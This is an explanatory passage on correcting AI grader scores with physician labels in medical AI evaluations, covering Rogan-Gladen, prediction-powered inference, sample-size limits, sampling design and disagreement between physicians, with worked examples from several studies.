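Even when a grader's total matches the physicians', its error rates still need to be measured. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. GPT-5 marked almost 19 percentage points fewer criteria as met than the physicians did, and the largest open models marked too many. The project chose gpt-oss-120b partly for its calibration, but it also ran the more informative test of checking agreement separately on met and unmet criteria. As in the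 earlier HealthBench calculation, errors that cancel out for a strong model can still inflate a weaker model's score.

### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the grader's average on a large set of answers and adds the average difference between physicians and grader on a labelled sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{grader's mean} + \text{mean of (physician} - \text{grader) on the sample}$$

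Suppose the grader in the example grades 2,000 of its own answers and passes 73%. Physicians label another 200 and pass 119, while the grader passes 144 of the same 200. The average difference between the physicians' and the grader's labels is −25/200, or −12.5 percentage points, so the corrected pass rate is 60.5%. The same arithmetic works for scores on a five-point scale, unlike the simple Rogan-Gladen formula.

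The difference measured on one model's answers also can't be used to correct another model's score. The grader scores its own answers 13 points too high on average, and subtracting 13 from the rival's 62% would give 49%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the precision of each method. The table applies them to the grader's own answers in the example. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, and the last column shows how many physician labels would give the same precision without a grader.

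| Method | Standard error | Equivalent physician labels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 physician labels alone | 0.035 | 200 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.049 | about 100 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.031 | about 250 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.028 | about 300 |

With the ordinary version, 2,000 verdicts from the grader add about as much information as 50 more physician labels. The gain is small because the physician's label minus the grader's verdict varies almost as much as the label itself. This difference is 0 for 81% of answers, −1 for 16% and +1 for 3%. A grader that made the same error on every answer would be much easier to correct.

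The weighted version, often called PPI++, multiplies the grader's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the standard error. A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the ordinary method. Here the best weight is about 0.61, and the grader then improves precision as much as about 100 more physician labels would.

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a worse estimate than the physicians' grades alone. It estimates specificity from the roughly 80 incorrect answers in the sample, and dividing by 0.55 magnifies any error in that estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that in large samples Rogan-Gladen is never more precise than prediction-powered inference when physicians label a random sample of the answers being graded.

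The researchers also tested the methods on people's votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged whether Claude Opus 4 or each of three rivals had given the better answer. The researchers used the votes on about 10% of the pairs, or 41 to 49 votes, to correct the verdicts on the rest. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits and calculated 90% intervals, which should contain the true win rate nine times out of ten.

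Without correction, the intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of grader and rival. With the weighted method, they contained it about as often as they should, but their average width was 0.27 to 0.30. A simple calculation for 41 to 49 votes without any grader gives narrower intervals, 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The correction made the estimate valid, but the graders seem to have added no useful precision. Rogan-Gladen's intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly the whole range of possible win rates.

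A more accurate grader makes the corrected score more precise. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, combined Claude 3 Sonnet's grades with 30 human annotations to measure the quality of product search results at Amazon. Adding the model's grades reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations alone would have given.

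The grader costs so little that it can be worthwhile even if it saves only a few physician reviews. At the Wisconsin study's prices for clinical summaries, 2,000 verdicts from the grader would cost $100, while 50 more physician reviews would cost $2,500. The 200 physician reviews needed for the correction would still cost $10,000 for each model.

### How many labels are enough

The number of labels depends on the precision required and on how well the grader predicts physicians' verdicts. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, measures the latter with *R*², the squared correlation between the two. If *n*\* physician labels would be enough without a grader, the number needed with one can't fall below

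$$n^* (1 - R^2)$$

however many answers the grader scores. In the example, *R*² is 0.37 for the grader's own answers and 0.50 for the rival's. The table applies Kim's limit to a model that is right 60% of the time.

| 95% margin of error | Physicians alone | With a grader, *R*² = 0.37 | With a grader, *R*² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 92 | 58 | 46 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 233 | 185 |
| ±3 points | 1,024 | 647 | 513 |
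| ±2 points | 2,305 | 1,456 | 1,155 |

A few hundred labels are therefore enough to tell whether a model is right about 60% or 75% of the time, but not to rank models that are only two points apart, like the leaders in the mental-health test. Having physicians label different models' answers to the same questions can reduce the number of labels needed, since some questions are hard for every model.

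In Kim's own, more favourable example, the *R*² is 0.70, and 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 model-graded answers give the same precision as 200 human reviews alone. With the invented grader's *R*² of 0.37, the same precision would take about 131 human reviews. Medical graders may often be closer to the invented one. GPT-4.1's rubric scores on LiveMedBench had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores. That is an *R*² of 0.29, which would reduce the number of human reviews needed by at most 29%.

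Graders also save fewer physician labels when they grade the strongest models, whose mistakes are rare. If a model is right more than half the time and the grader is wrong as often as the model, the grader can save at most half the labels and may save far less. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the grader misjudges 10% of its answers, half by accepting wrong answers and half by rejecting correct ones, the grader saves only about 20% of the labels.

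*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says that about 200 labels can give a Rogan-Gladen interval narrower than 0.1, but the width depends on the model's true accuracy. In the paper's example, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and marks 30% of answers correct, which corresponds to a true rate of zero. The interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below zero. For a model that is right 60% of the time, the same grader and number of labels would give an interval about 0.17 wide, while the labels alone would give one about 0.14 wide.

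Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a corrected grader can be less precise than people alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena beat human-only evaluation with the same number of labels, though GPT-4.1-mini beat it on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

Physicians can also label more answers where the grader is weak. In Kim's example of two equally large groups of answers, with an *R*² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, the best design has physicians label 33 answers in the first group and 61 in the second. This usually takes only modestly fewer labels than labelling both groups at the same rate, at most about 13% fewer in the cases Kim calculated.

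### Error rates that do not carry over

Rogan-Gladen may be preferable despite its lower precision because it still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a simulation in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), its bias stayed below 0.007 when the labelled sample had a different share of correct answers from the test set. The paper's own method, which uses the labelled sample to learn how grader scores correspond to true scores, was off by as much as 0.14.

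However, the error rates may change with the model or the prompt. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) contains the figures to test this. Four models answered clinical questions, many of which lacked important information. They used either an ordinary prompt or one that told them to list the missing evidence and avoid a definite answer without it. GPT-5.4-nano graded the answers and flagged overconfident ones as unsafe. It flagged 49.3% with the ordinary prompt and 24.7% with the cautious one.

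Three physicians reviewed 66 usable answers. The grader flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, so its sensitivity to unsafe answers was 1.00. It also flagged 45% of the safe ones, so its specificity was 0.55. With these values, the formula gives a true unsafe rate of about 8% with the ordinary prompt and an impossible −37% with the cautious one.

The corrected rate is negative even with specificity at 0.67, the upper end of its 95% interval. Even if every flag on the cautious answers had been a false alarm, specificity on them would have been at least 0.75. The grader must therefore have raised false alarms less often on those answers than in the physicians' sample, which deliberately included answers to incomplete questions and answers written under instructions to commit to a diagnosis.

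This also casts doubt on the size of the improvement. If about 8% of the ordinary answers were unsafe, the cautious prompt can have prevented at most 8 points' worth of unsafe answers, so most of the 24.7-point drop was in false alarms. The 8% is very uncertain, but in another set of 120 answers, physicians considered 6.7% unsafe while the grader flagged 44%. Afrasyab recommends treating the grader's results as evidence of the direction of an effect rather than of absolute rates. Having physicians label a random sample of answers from each prompt would show how large the improvement was.

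The rate of false alarms probably also depended on which model wrote the answers. GPT-5.4-nano rated more answers unsafe than a second grader, Claude Sonnet 5, did. The gap was 54 percentage points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 5 for answers from Grok 4.3. When the two graders disagreed, the physicians agreed with Sonnet in all 46 cases they could judge.

### Choosing the answers to label

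The simplest valid sample is a random one. If physicians label only short answers, or only those the grader flagged, the average difference between grader and physician scores in the sample may not apply to the remaining answers. Physicians must also label enough examples of each kind of criterion, because grader offsets on HealthBench differ between kinds.

Random sampling works badly for rare faults. If one conversation in 100 mentions self-harm, a random sample of 200 will contain about two, too few to estimate sensitivity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a non-medical study, had three labelled examples for estimating specificity in one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero.

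Researchers can instead label more of the suspicious cases and then weight the results. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) did this with 14,274 claims that an automated check had accepted. A blinded expert review covered 100 of them:

| Claims | Reviewed | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |
| Disputed by a second grader | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

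Five of the 100 sampled claims were incorrect. Disputed claims were overrepresented in the sample, and weighting disputed and undisputed claims by their actual numbers gives an estimated error rate of 3.2%, or about 452 incorrect claims (95% interval 95 to 963). All five errors were small departures from the guidelines, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. The estimate covers only accepted claims, so it doesn't show how many correct claims the check rejected.

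Physicians should label answers without seeing the grader's verdict. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of a mental-health chatbot, had clinicians label a random sample of conversations blind and used those labels to measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), by contrast, the physicians appear to have seen GPT-4o-mini's verdict on each answer. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority of three physicians on 96.2% of 79 answers, with a kappa of 0.911, while kappa between pairs of physicians was only 0.54 to 0.61. Seeing the verdict may have moved their labels closer to it. If so, a correction based on those labels would be too small. The sample was also balanced across GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, so it would need weighting before it could be used to correct a total.

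### When physicians disagree

These methods correct a score to what the physicians in the sample would have given, not to the medical truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way of settling disagreements, but in practice the result can depend on who does the labelling. In the Japanese version of HealthBench, Hisada and colleagues found that two physicians' scores for the same conversation differed by 23.5 points on average.

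Much of that difference will average out over many conversations, but a physician's general strictness won't. If one physician labelled all of model A's answers and another all of model B's, typical differences in strictness between HealthBench physicians could easily throw off the corrected gap between the models by ten points. More labels from the same two people wouldn't reduce this error. The same physicians should therefore label answers from every model, mixed together and with the models' names hidden.

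Some labels are unreliable. Afrasyab excluded one physician's ratings from one part of the review because that physician had called 87.8% of the answers unsafe, after calling 5.8% unsafe in another set, and had given nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers. If this physician had been the only one grading, there would have been no other ratings for comparison, and the correction would have moved the score towards the unreliable ones.
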